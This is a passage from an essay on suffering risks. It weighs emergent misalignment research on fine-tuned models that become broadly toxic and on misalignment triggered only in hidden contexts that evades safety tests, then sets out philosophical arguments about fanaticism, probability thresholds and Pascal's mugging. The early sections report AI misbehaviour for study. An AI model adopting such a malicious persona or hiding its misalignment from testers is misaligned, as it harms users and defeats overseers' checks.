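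Developers of today's language models cannot follow this advice fully, because the models learn from text full of descriptions of suffering. But developers can still choose which behaviour to reward, so a model might learn about torture without acquiring a goal that refers to it. The protection this gives depends on how easily further training can turn that knowledge into malicious behaviour.

### Evidence from emergent misalignment

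Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested this more directly. Betley and colleagues took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic ways when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment". Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and the models seem to have picked up on what the code implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

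Yudkowsky thought this was possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to that point. In a mailing-list post, Clark (2025) quotes him as saying it suggests that good things are getting tangled up together in a "central preference vector". If so, training a model to behave well in one way might make it behave well in many others. However, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, the page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* calls the finding a positive but minor update, which suggests that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than expected.

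The same finding is less comforting for reversed-sign failures. If many kinds of good behaviour depend on one thing inside a model, a single change could reverse many of them together. The change wouldn't have to be a sign error, since bad examples from one narrow task were enough.

Later studies looked for the cause inside the models, using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature, which was more effective than any other at steering the original model towards misalignment. Quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text activated this feature most strongly, and it appears to represent a whole character rather than a single trait.

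Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four models with public parameters. Strengthening individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

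These results are fairly strong evidence that malicious behaviour is close to good behaviour in such models, in the sense relevant to Yudkowsky's principle, which is that a small internal change can lead from one to the other. They are much weaker evidence that the exact opposite of human values is close. Villains in human stories mostly want power, revenge or admiration, and few want to fill the universe with as much suffering as possible. Clark also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the models had learned to "be performatively evil in general". A model playing a villain may praise Hitler when asked for its opinion, but that doesn't mean it would pursue a cruel plan consistently for years.

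The effect is also uneven, which counts against a clean reversal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but varied from question to question. They also found some signs that the misaligned models' scores rose and fell with those of the same models before developers trained them to act as assistants. That would fit the explanation in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. Such erosion is dangerous in a different way from a reversal of the model's goals. One forum critic goes further and argues that the experiments show misalignment spreads poorly, because the strongest effects occurred when the training and the test questions both involved giving advice.

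On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general. They found no strong example. Broad misalignment may therefore be hard to avoid when someone trains a model on bad examples, even by accident.

This research makes some of the steps towards a catastrophe more plausible, namely that an AI would know enough about human values to act against them and would remain competent while doing so. It doesn't estimate how often developers would cause such a change by mistake, because the researchers chose the harmful training data on purpose. It also doesn't show that people would be unable to stop the model.

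There is also some reason to worry that people would not notice such a fault. Anyone who read a few lines of the faulty GPT-2's output could see that something was wrong. But Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing about the work of the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes models whose misalignment appears only in certain contexts, such as when someone mentions the sea. These models can pass standard safety tests because the testers don't know which triggers to try.

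## The view that tiny probabilities of enormous suffering count in full

Someone who puts the chance of an s-risk at one in a billion might still think preventing it matters more than almost anything else, because so many beings would suffer. Philosophers call the principle behind this view fanaticism. Few people find it attractive at first, but the arguments for it rest on assumptions that are hard to give up.

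### Fanaticism about gains and about losses

Let p∗y stand for a gamble that produces outcome y with probability p and otherwise leaves things at a neutral baseline, 0. The sign ≻ means "is better than" and ≺ means "is worse than". In this notation, Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines two principles:

- *Positive fanaticism*: for every finite good x ≻ 0 and every probability p > 0, there is a finite good y such that p∗y ≻ x.
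- *Negative fanaticism*: for every finite loss x ≺ 0 and every probability p > 0, there is a finite loss y such that p∗y ≺ x.

Negative fanaticism is the version of fanaticism that matters for s-risks. If it is true, then for any certain harm and any probability, however small, there is some larger harm so bad that it would be better to accept the certain harm than to run that risk of the larger one. For example, it would be better for a million people to be tortured than to run a one-in-a-trillion risk of some large enough harm.

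The principle leaves open how large that harm must be and whether the universe could contain it. A person could accept negative fanaticism and still ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁵ victims because they think 10²⁵ is too few. Settling such a case requires a rate of exchange between probability and the number of victims, which expected value provides but fanaticism alone does not.

Russell distinguishes a claim about value and a claim about risk within fanaticism. For losses, the first is that there is no limit to how bad things can get, and the second is that a tiny chance of something bad enough can justify a large sacrifice. People who maximise expected value accept a strong version of the second claim, in which a harm's weight is exactly proportional to its probability. Fanaticism doesn't require exact proportionality. Someone who squared every probability before multiplying it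 by the size of the harm would treat one in a million as one in a trillion, but a large enough harm at those odds would still outweigh any certain one. Within this kind of calculation, one can avoid fanaticism only by limiting how bad things can get or by giving some positive probabilities no weight.

### From a certain harm to a one-in-a-million risk

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* presents several arguments that do not assume expected value. The simplest, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, is about saving lives but also works for harms. A 99% chance that a hundred people will suffer a year of torture seems worse than a certainty that ten people will. A 98.01% chance that a thousand people will suffer it seems worse still. We can repeat this step indefinitely, each time cutting the probability by 1% of its value and multiplying the number of victims by ten.

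| Step | Probability | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 99% | 100 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 1,000 |
| 57 | About 56% | 10⁵⁸ |
| 1,375 | Just under one in a million | 10¹³⁷⁶ |

If every prospect is worse than the one before it, the last is worse than the first. The certain torture of ten people would then be better than a one-in-a-million risk of 10¹³⁷⁶ victims. Adding more steps would bring the probability as close to zero as one likes, and the sequence could also start with a billion victims.

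The argument has two premises. The first is transitivity, which says that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. The second is that the sequence has no sharp break, so enough extra victims can always outweigh a 1% cut in probability. Wilkinson calls a general version of this premise Minimal Tradeoffs. The cut being the same proportion each time matters because if extra victims could outweigh a cut of only 1% at the first step, 0.1% at the next, then 0.01% and so on, the probability would never fall below about 98.9%.

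Giving up transitivity creates a well-known problem. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper describes the problem as a series of improvements that leaves us worse off. Rejecting transitivity also may not prevent the fanatical choice. If someone facing the one-in-a-million risk can move back up the table one row at a time, and accepts every move that looks like an improvement, they will end up choosing certain torture for ten people.

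Denying the other premise means that at some probability, no increase in the number of victims can outweigh a 1% cut in that probability. If this happens at around 50%, a person would accept any increase in the number of victims, even a trillionfold one, to reduce the probability from 50% to 49.5%. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories with this feature "timid" and fanatical ones "reckless". They show that every theory of uncertain prospects must be timid, reckless or non-transitive, and consider all three unpalatable.

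Wilkinson admits that a reader might willingly accept timidity to avoid fanaticism. The sequence also has little bearing on any real s-risk, because 10¹³⁷⁶ victims could not fit into the future that Bostrom describes, which has room for 10⁵⁸ simulated lives. The table reaches 10⁵⁸ victims while the probability is still 56%. Adding only 10% more victims at each step would bring the total after 1,375 steps to about 8 × 10⁵⁷, which just fits. But anyone who agrees that a 10% rise in victims outweighs a 1% cut in probability, however small the probability already is, has come much closer to assuming that risks should be ranked by expected value.

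### A dilemma about scale

Another of Wilkinson's arguments is against the view that some probabilities are too small for even the greatest harm to outweigh a lesser certain one. Someone with this view might think that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a catastrophe, however large, is less bad than certain torture for a thousand people. Wilkinson would ask them to compare the same chance with smaller certain harms, down to a single bruise.

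They might say that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough catastrophe is worse than a certain bruise. But if both harms grow by the same factor until the certain one is as bad as torture for a thousand people, they must reverse their ranking and call the certain harm worse. This violates what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence.

Alternatively, they might say that a bruise that is sure to happen is worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance of any catastrophe. Then, somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where a bruise at the higher probability is at least as bad as any catastrophe at the lower one. A difference in probability too small to measure would matter more than the difference between a bruise and a universe of torture.

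Wilkinson finds both answers absurd, but the first is easier to accept. Many people are more cautious when more is at stake, and someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can be expects rankings to change with scale. People with lexical views would also deny that any number of bruises is as bad as torture.

### Suffering in distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Beckstead and Thomas raise a more powerful objection to timidity, which Russell sets out in detail. It concerns whether suffering that nobody here can affect should influence a choice. In this version for losses, someone must choose between two local risks, and the number of victims in a distant galaxy depends on the same chance event.

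| | In 99% of cases | In 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Local risk A | 90 victims | None |
| Local risk B | None | 10 victims |
| Distant galaxy, whatever we choose | 10 victims | None |
| A plus the distant galaxy | 100 victims | None |
| B plus the distant galaxy | 10 victims | 10 victims |

Risk A is clearly worse than risk B, since it brings more victims and is far more likely to occur. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant to the choice, A must still be worse when we add that galaxy's victims to both options. The totals in the last two rows are then a 99% chance of a hundred victims and a certainty of ten, the two options compared in the first step of the long sequence. The same method justifies all the later steps, so a timid person who rejects any step has to let the choice between two local risks depend on what happens in another galaxy.

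The same premises also justify much larger steps. The cases in which a risk of n victims happens can be divided into two equally likely halves. Locally, n + 1 victims in the first half are worse than n victims in the second, because the probability is the same and there is one more victim. If both options also include n distant victims in the first half, the first option becomes 2n + 1 victims at half the original probability, and the second becomes n victims at the full probability. The first option is still worse. Starting from ten certain victims, twenty such steps lead to a probability of 1 in 1,048,576 of about 11.5 million victims.

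This matters more for s-risks than the 1,375 steps do. The exchange rate almost exactly matches expected value, and the numbers are far smaller than the 10²⁵ victims in earlier examples. Anyone who accepts that the distance of suffering is irrelevant, and that only the number of victims matters, has a reason to take a one-in-a-million risk of a real s-risk very seriously.

Wilkinson raises a related "Egyptology Objection". If the total badness of the world has a limit, and the suffering of past people counts towards it, then the more people suffered in ancient Egypt, the closer the world already is to the limit and the less new victims add to the badness. Whether to accept a harm that is certain or run a small risk of a larger one could then depend on Egyptian history. The objection comes from population ethics, where philosophers use it against the view that we should maximise average happiness.

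One can avoid this result by insisting that adding the same settled facts to both options never changes which is better. Wilkinson has a further objection to people who accept this but reject fanaticism, based on uncertainty about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty includes small chances of extremely good and extremely bad histories, then, counting that history, a tiny risk of an enormous harm can make every bad total at least as likely as the certain harm does, and some more likely. Everyone should then prefer the certain harm. But if archaeologists found out exactly what had happened, the non-fanatic would go back to preferring the risk, whatever the discovery was. It seems irrational to make a choice that any possible discovery would lead one to regret.

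### What the victims would choose

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues from the point of view of the people at risk. A volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat can head for only one. It is certain to reach the small island, where n people live, and has a probability p of reaching the large one, where m people live. Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island. Each person's chance of rescue is n ÷ (n + m) if the boat heads for the small island and pm ÷ (n + m) if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island therefore gives everyone a better chance of rescue if pm is greater than n, however small p is.

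Now suppose that everyone knows where everyone lives. The same numbers of people survive with the same probabilities, and it shouldn't matter who they are. So if the risky rescue was better before, it is better now.

The argument can also be reversed to cover torture. Imagine 20,000,010 people, divided at random into one group of ten and another of 20 million. Either the ten are tortured for certain, or there is a one-in-a-million chance that the 20 million are. Before anyone knows their group, each person's chance of torture is about one in two million in the first case and one in a million in the second. So everyone has reason to prefer that the ten be tortured. Even a person who usually ignores tiny probabilities would agree, since the choice is between a smaller and a larger chance of the same harm.

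Kowalczyk's conclusion is only about which outcome is better, and leaves open what anyone ought to do. Someone could therefore accept it and still object that it would be wrong to subject ten identifiable people to guaranteed torture for everyone else's sake.

This case also differs from most s-risks because the 20,000,010 people exist whatever happens, whereas most victims of an s-risk would exist only if it occurred. A digital mind that would otherwise never exist has no safer life to prefer. To apply to these victims, the argument needs the further premise that it is bad to create a being whose life is torment, even though the being would otherwise not exist. Most people accept that premise, but far fewer accept that it is equally important to create happy beings, so Kowalczyk's kind of argument extends more easily to future suffering than to future happiness.

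### Is fanaticism more plausible for losses?

Most of these arguments apply to both gains and losses, because one can replace every gain with an equal loss and reverse the rankings. But Russell shows that negative fanaticism can hold without positive fanaticism. Suppose the value of a world with n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, with negative values of n standing for unhappy lives. Adding happy lives then brings the value closer to 0 without ever reaching it, while each extra unhappy life doubles how bad the world is. On this formula, one certain happy life is better than a 50% chance of any number of happy lives, but a one-in-a-million chance of twenty unhappy lives is worse than one certain unhappy life.

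Almost everyone would consider that far too cautious, but the example fits a general result. Russell proves that a set of fairly modest principles, including the principle that settled facts about distant places are irrelevant, implies at least one of the two kinds of fanaticism. The formula leads to the negative kind because it makes people cautious about both gains and losses. Its mirror image, 2ⁿ, makes people love risk, so that they would give up one certain happy life for a 50% chance of two, and this leads to the positive kind. A cautious person who accepts Russell's principles and wants only one kind of fanaticism will therefore probably accept the negative kind, which gives s-risks great weight.

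Intuitions about torture also support the idea that badness has no limit. It is hard to believe that someone's agony matters less because a trillion others are already in agony. It is much easier to believe that the trillionth happy life adds less to the world than the first, or that nobody loses anything if a happy person never exists.

Examples involving torture give less support to the idea that tiny probabilities should count. If ten people are tortured to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, their suffering will almost certainly achieve nothing. That seems at least as objectionable as giving up ten happy lives for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. Thinking about torture makes each step of the long sequence more convincing but the conclusion harder to accept.

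Wilkinson thinks we should distrust our reaction to the conclusion, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Two of these experiments are about losses, so people seem to neglect small risks of harm as well as small chances of gain. But the mistake of ignoring a 1% chance is weak evidence that ignoring a one in a trillion chance is also a mistake.

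Kowalczyk has a more charitable explanation of the same reluctance. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, so donating seems slightly better than saving one person for certain. But if the expert's estimate could be wrong by even 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so even a fanatic should be unsure whether to donate. Reluctance to act on very small probabilities may therefore reflect doubt about the estimates, in which case it is no evidence against fanaticism.

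The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that even people who are unsure which view of risk is right should act as fanaticism recommends. On this argument, a 10% chance that enormous stakes count in full is enough, because a tenth of an enormous stake is still enormous. However, multiplying the stakes of a moral view by the probability that it is true applies the fanatic's rule to the choice between moral views, and someone who rejects that rule for ordinary gambles can reject it here too.

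### Trouble with infinite expectations

Russell's main objection is that some of the principles behind fanaticism contradict each other. The problem comes from a version of the St Petersburg game, which for losses goes as follows. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss there are 2 victims, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected number of victims is

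(2 × ½) + (4 × ¼) + (8 × ⅛) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although the actual number is always finite. Call this lottery W. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but one victim fewer at every level: 1, 3, 7 and so on. Each of them is clearly less bad than W.

If distant events never matter, then X here and Y in a distant galaxy should together be less bad than W in both places. But Russell links the lotteries with an extra coin flip. On heads, X has 1 victim and Y has one fewer than twice W's number. On tails, X and Y swap. When W has 4 victims, for example, one of X and Y has 1 and the other has 7, for a total of 8, the same as two copies of W. The totals are equal however the coins land, so X and Y together cannot be less bad than W in both places.

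So distant events must sometimes matter, unless one gives up the assumption that only the number of victims counts or a basic principle called stochastic dominance. Under that principle, one lottery is worse than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of badness and more likely to reach some level. A weaker rule is still possible, in which distant events are irrelevant only for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The argument with the distant galaxy and the twenty steps need only this weaker rule. But Russell doubts that there is a good reason to believe it that isn't also a reason to believe the stronger rule, which is false.

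Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley is weaker. It relies on the principle that if one option would look no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Fanatics violate this principle themselves. They prefer W to a slightly worse lottery run with separate coins. Once they learn the second lottery's result, its number of victims is finite, while W's expected number is still infinite. They will therefore wish they had chosen the second lottery, whatever its result. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism.

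Expected values can also be undefined. Suppose there is a ½ chance of 2 happy lives, a ¼ chance of 4 miserable ones, a ⅛ chance of 8 happy ones, and so on. If a happy life counts as +1 and a miserable one as −1, the expected value is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A person who cares only about suffering avoids this problem, but the expected amount of suffering in the same gamble is infinite.

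Defenders of fanaticism often reply that many sensible principles fail in infinite cases. A full hotel with infinitely many rooms can take another guest if everyone moves up one room, but this is no reason to expect the same of an ordinary hotel. Kowalczyk's own premises also conflict when infinitely many people might exist, a problem Kowalczyk compares to a puzzle Galileo noticed. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, yet each whole number has exactly one square. Mathematicians did not conclude that counting finite collections was unreliable. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson maintains that the argument from ancient Egypt survives Russell's objection and a similar one by Zachary Goodsell.

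These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the case for fanaticism. Much of its appeal was that it followed from simple principles without exceptions, and its defenders now need exceptions. The problem can arise even if the universe is finite, whenever someone gives positive probability to an endless series of larger and larger finite populations. Russell remains undecided, and writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

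In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it leads to paradox, as it does when values are huge. This is a good reply to someone who defends fanaticism only because expected value implies it, but a weaker one to the long-sequence argument, which requires only ordinary comparisons between each prospect and the next.

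### Between fanaticism and its opposite

Most real decisions about s-risks involve small changes in a probability that may be large. Someone who puts the chance of an s-risk at one in twenty might be able to reduce it by only one in a billion. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that voting and efforts to prevent extinction have the same structure. People who dislike fanaticism will probably want to avoid it in these cases too, by always preferring a large enough sure benefit to a small enough change in probability.

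Tarsney shows that ignoring tiny shifts in probability leads to circular preferences. In one example, a person facing a million equally likely futures is offered a million deals. Each deal spares one person from torture in every future but adds 1,000,001 victims in one future, a different one each time. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million shifts will accept every deal. By the end, a million people have been spared and 1,000,001 victims added in every future, so one extra victim is certain. The person must therefore prefer the starting point to the final outcome, despite having judged each deal an improvement.

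This result doesn't establish fanaticism. Tarsney recommends a middle position, in which a person may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a tiny reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. Such a person could turn down many of the deals that a fanatic would turn down, or accept most of them, as long as they remembered their earlier choices and stopped before the certain loss. On this view, it could be rational for one person to devote a career to a one-in-a-billion reduction in s-risk and for another to spend the same effort on malaria.

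## The view that tiny probabilities may be set aside

Most people who met Pascal's mugger would keep their wallets, and several theories imply that they would be right. The best known is that one should ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold. Others appeal to unnoticed possibilities that balance the mugger's offer, to the difference between a long shot and a fantasy, to the bad effects of rewarding threats, or to a limit on how bad any outcome can be. These theories differ a good deal in whether they would also justify ignoring s-risks.

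### A threshold for probabilities

In Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Satan offers Pascal a bet on a coin toss. If the coin lands on heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If it lands on tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that even if humanity accepts every offer for a billion years, the chance of a single heads is one in a googolplex. The expected value is still excellent, so Pascal accepts, and the coin lands on tails. Giving full weight to tiny probabilities can therefore increase suffering, and here it almost guarantees a billion years of torture.

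Pascal could have refused by using *probability discounting*, which means ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold and calculating expected value from the rest. The eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in response to the St Petersburg game. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has argued that people should do it, and Nicholas Smith has argued that it is permissible. Kosonen reports three proposed thresholds and the reasons for them.

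| Who | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which keeps nobody awake |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Slightly less than the chance that a fair coin lands on tails 50 times in a row |

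Buffon's reason is weaker than it looks. A 1 in 10,000 risk every day adds up to about 1 in 28 over a year, and people who never think about the daily risk still buy life insurance. Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, so two sensible people can use different ones. Kosonen finds a subjective threshold more plausible for choices about one's own life than for ethics, where the question is which prospect is better or worse for everyone.

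Any threshold also creates a sudden jump. Under Monton's, a chance of 1 in 2 quadrillion still counts, so a large enough prize at those odds is better than any sure good, but at slightly longer odds no prize is large enough. The first result seems almost as fanatical as the choices the threshold was meant to prevent. Kosonen, following Beckstead and Thomas, concludes that no threshold would exclude all the objectionable choices without also excluding acceptable ones, though a vague threshold might reduce the problem.

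### Dividing one risk into many

Suppose the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 10,000 and the total risk of astronomical suffering is 1 in 1,000. Treated as a single outcome, the risk is above the threshold and counts in full. But someone could also divide it into a hundred separate routes, such as an AI simulating alien civilisations or building robots that suffer, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Every route is below the threshold, so a person who checks them one at a time will ignore them all, even though the total risk is still 1 in 1,000.

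Kosonen makes the same point with the example of an asteroid that causes human extinction between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055. Every possible future is extremely improbable if it is described in enough detail. The splitting problem also affects the Center for Reducing Suffering's argument that many unlikely routes to an s-risk could together have a non-negligible probability. That argument works only if one adds up the probabilities of the routes before applying the threshold, so a defender of discounting has to justify that order.

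One proposal is to treat outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. Two routes to exactly the same amount of suffering would then count as one outcome, but few routes would match exactly. Kosonen notes that human extinction on 15 February differs slightly in value from extinction on 16 February, so the two would still count as separate outcomes. The total risk of extinction could then be arbitrarily high even if each outcome had a negligible probability.

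A better solution is *Tail Discounting*, which means ranking all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a sliver at each end whose total probability equals the threshold. In the example, the worst ten routes have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, so one ignores them and still counts the other ninety. Finer descriptions make no difference, because only the ranking and the running total matter. However, the ten ignored routes are the worst ones, which are the main concern of many people who work on s-risks.

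### The risk itself, or the difference one person makes

Someone who spends a career working to prevent s-risks might reduce their probability by only one in a billion. Under Tail Discounting, that reduction can still count as a slight improvement, because the threshold applies to the probability of the outcomes, and a total risk of 1 in 1,000 is well above it.

*State Discounting*, another version that Kosonen examines, gives a different answer. To compare two actions, we look at the circumstances in which their results would differ and ignore any circumstance that is too improbable. The career prevents an s-risk only in circumstances where the s-risk would happen without the career but not with it. These have a probability of one in a billion, so we ignore them, and the career seems to achieve nothing.

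This version leads to preferences that go round in a circle, as Tarsney's million deals did. Kosonen's example uses a threshold of 2% and a random number from 1 to 100:

- Ticket A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Ticket B always pays $10.
- Ticket C pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

A is better than B, because A's 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and is worth $20. B is better than C, because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is too small to count. But C is better than A, because C pays a dollar more on every number from 3 to 100, and the only other number on which they differ is 2, which has a 1% chance and so doesn't count.

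Applying the threshold to each person's contribution could also be disastrous. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a great many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough operators try, one of them will almost certainly succeed. If each operator ignores their own tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. The operators could avoid this by asking whether the whole group has a good chance of making a difference. But then what an operator ought to do would depend on the choices of strangers whom they cannot influence. An operator should fire if there are enough other systems, but should not bother if the same system is the only one on Earth.

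### A ticket worth paying to keep

Tail Discounting avoids these circles but has a problem with *money pumps*, sequences of choices that lead to a sure loss although each choice looks sensible to the person making it. Kosonen considers this one of the hardest problems for every version of discounting. The following example uses Kosonen's prizes and probabilities with a closely related version of discounting. The threshold is set at 2%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

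Anna holds a ticket that has a 98% chance of paying $1. In the remaining 2% of cases, someone tosses a coin, and she either wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. She therefore has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. The probability of the loss is below her threshold, so she ignores it and values the ticket at 99 cents.

A trader now offers to make Anna's ticket final for half a cent. If she declines and the 2% case comes up, he will offer to cancel the coin toss for free. She knows she would accept, because by then her chance of losing a million dollars would be 50%. Declining therefore gives her a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, which she values at 98 cents. Paying leaves her with her original ticket minus half a cent, which she values at about 98.5 cents. So she pays, and whatever happens next, she is half a cent worse off than if she had declined both offers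 and kept the ticket.

Defenders of discounting have several possible replies. Anna could plan to keep the ticket and then stick to the plan, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. But if the 2% case came up, she would have to accept a 50% chance of losing a million dollars to win one dollar, when she could walk away without losing anything. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends that. Anna could also adopt a rule against paying for anything she could have for less, but the trader could get round it by offering a ticket with very slightly different odds, so that she was no longer paying for exactly what she already had.

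A third reply is that Anna never really had the option of keeping her ticket, since she knew she would cancel the toss. Kosonen answers that Anna lacked the option because of her preferences, which are what the money pump is meant to test. People who maximise expected value with no upper limit are also open to money pumps, as defenders can point out, but that is a reason to worry about both views.

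Nobody is likely to lose much money this way in practice. The more serious objection is that Anna would prefer her ticket to a 98% chance of $1 however large the loss was. If the loss were the torture of everyone on Earth instead of a million dollars, she would still accept a 1% chance of it for an extra 1% chance of a dollar.

### Are s-risks below any of the thresholds?

Most estimates of the probability of s-risks are too high for discounting to apply. If s-risks were a tenth as likely as extinction from AI, the Metaculus forecast would imply a probability of 0.3%, thirty times Buffon's threshold. Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 for a reversed-sign failure is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. It covers only one way an s-risk could come about, so comparing it alone with a threshold would repeat the mistake of splitting a risk into parts small enough to ignore.

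Kosonen reaches a similar conclusion about existential risk, noting that even a very conservative estimate gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next hundred years. A risk that is negligible over one year may not be negligible over a century, but statements about s-risks rarely specify a period.

One person's effect on the risk is much smaller. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests a rough upper limit for the average worker: the chance that everyone working on the problem will together make the difference, divided by the number of people. Suppose fifty people work on s-risks and together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing one. The average is then 1 in 500,000, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but four billion times Monton's.

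So the choice of threshold matters a lot for individuals. Monton's is so low that it excludes hardly any real project, and a donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an s-risk would still count. A threshold as high as Buffon's would exclude most individual work on s-risks, but it would also make voting in a national election to affect the result pointless.

### Everyday one-in-a-million risks

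*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* describes how much effort people put into guarding against risks of about this size. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is less than one in a million per flight. Airlines still train pilots in simulators to handle engine failures, and before each flight the pilots plan what to do if an engine stops during take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Few people consider either effort a case of Pascal's mugging.

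The post's reasoning implies that one should multiply the probability of such a risk by the stakes as usual, and that prevention may still not be worth the resources. The post leaves open whether a probability like 10⁻⁶⁰ should be treated differently.

Aviation is an imperfect comparison because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million risk on each would lead to dozens of crashes. The asteroid is a better comparison because a civilisation-ending impact, like an s-risk, might happen only once. Another commenter notes that the examples don't settle the separate worry that a person's chance of *affecting* a catastrophe may be negligible even if the catastrophe is fairly likely.

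Balfour discusses that worry in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery supplying the pub also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal puts the chance that the disease is real at one in a billion and the chance that the pint would stop it at one in a million, which makes the chance of both one in a quadrillion. If humanity could otherwise survive for a billion years, about ten quadrillion lives are at stake, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still worth more than the price of a pint.

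One in a quadrillion is twice Monton's threshold, so someone using that threshold might have to buy the drink too. They could refuse only if they included the 99% chance of early extinction before applying the threshold, which lowers the chance of saving the whole billion-year future to one in 100 quadrillion.

The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, because even his everyday choices could affect the future of humanity. Driving to one grocery shop takes him past an important diplomatic building, where he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The chance is minute, but so much is at stake that avoiding the collision matters more than the price of the groceries. Balfour presents this as an absurd result of maximising expected value. The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that a respectable estimate of the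 overall risk is enough to avoid Pascal's mugging, since people can accept that nuclear war is a serious danger and still not choose a supermarket on that basis.

### Possibilities that cancel out

Pascal answers the story about the envoy with another story. The shop near the diplomatic building has calming blue packaging, and the other has aggressive orange. If he supports the blue shop, some future leader may shop there and be less likely to start a war in a temper. Since he can invent such a story for either shop, he suggests ignoring all such stories.

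*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) develops this idea into a general reply, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. The mugger raises the possibility that Pascal will receive quadrillions of happy days if he hands over his wallet. But another stranger might give him the same reward for keeping it. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger's demand is also evidence against his story, because a being with such powers would have little need for a wallet.

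This reply has a major advantage over a threshold, because Pascal still maximises expected value and never ignores a probability merely for being small. He still counts the slight chance that driving his car will worsen climate change, because the harm is more likely than a benefit. Hiller and Hasan also consider a version of the splitting problem in which the mugger might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, each with a negligible probability. They reply that Pascal should still step back, because doing so makes the blow less likely at every instant and nothing offsets that.

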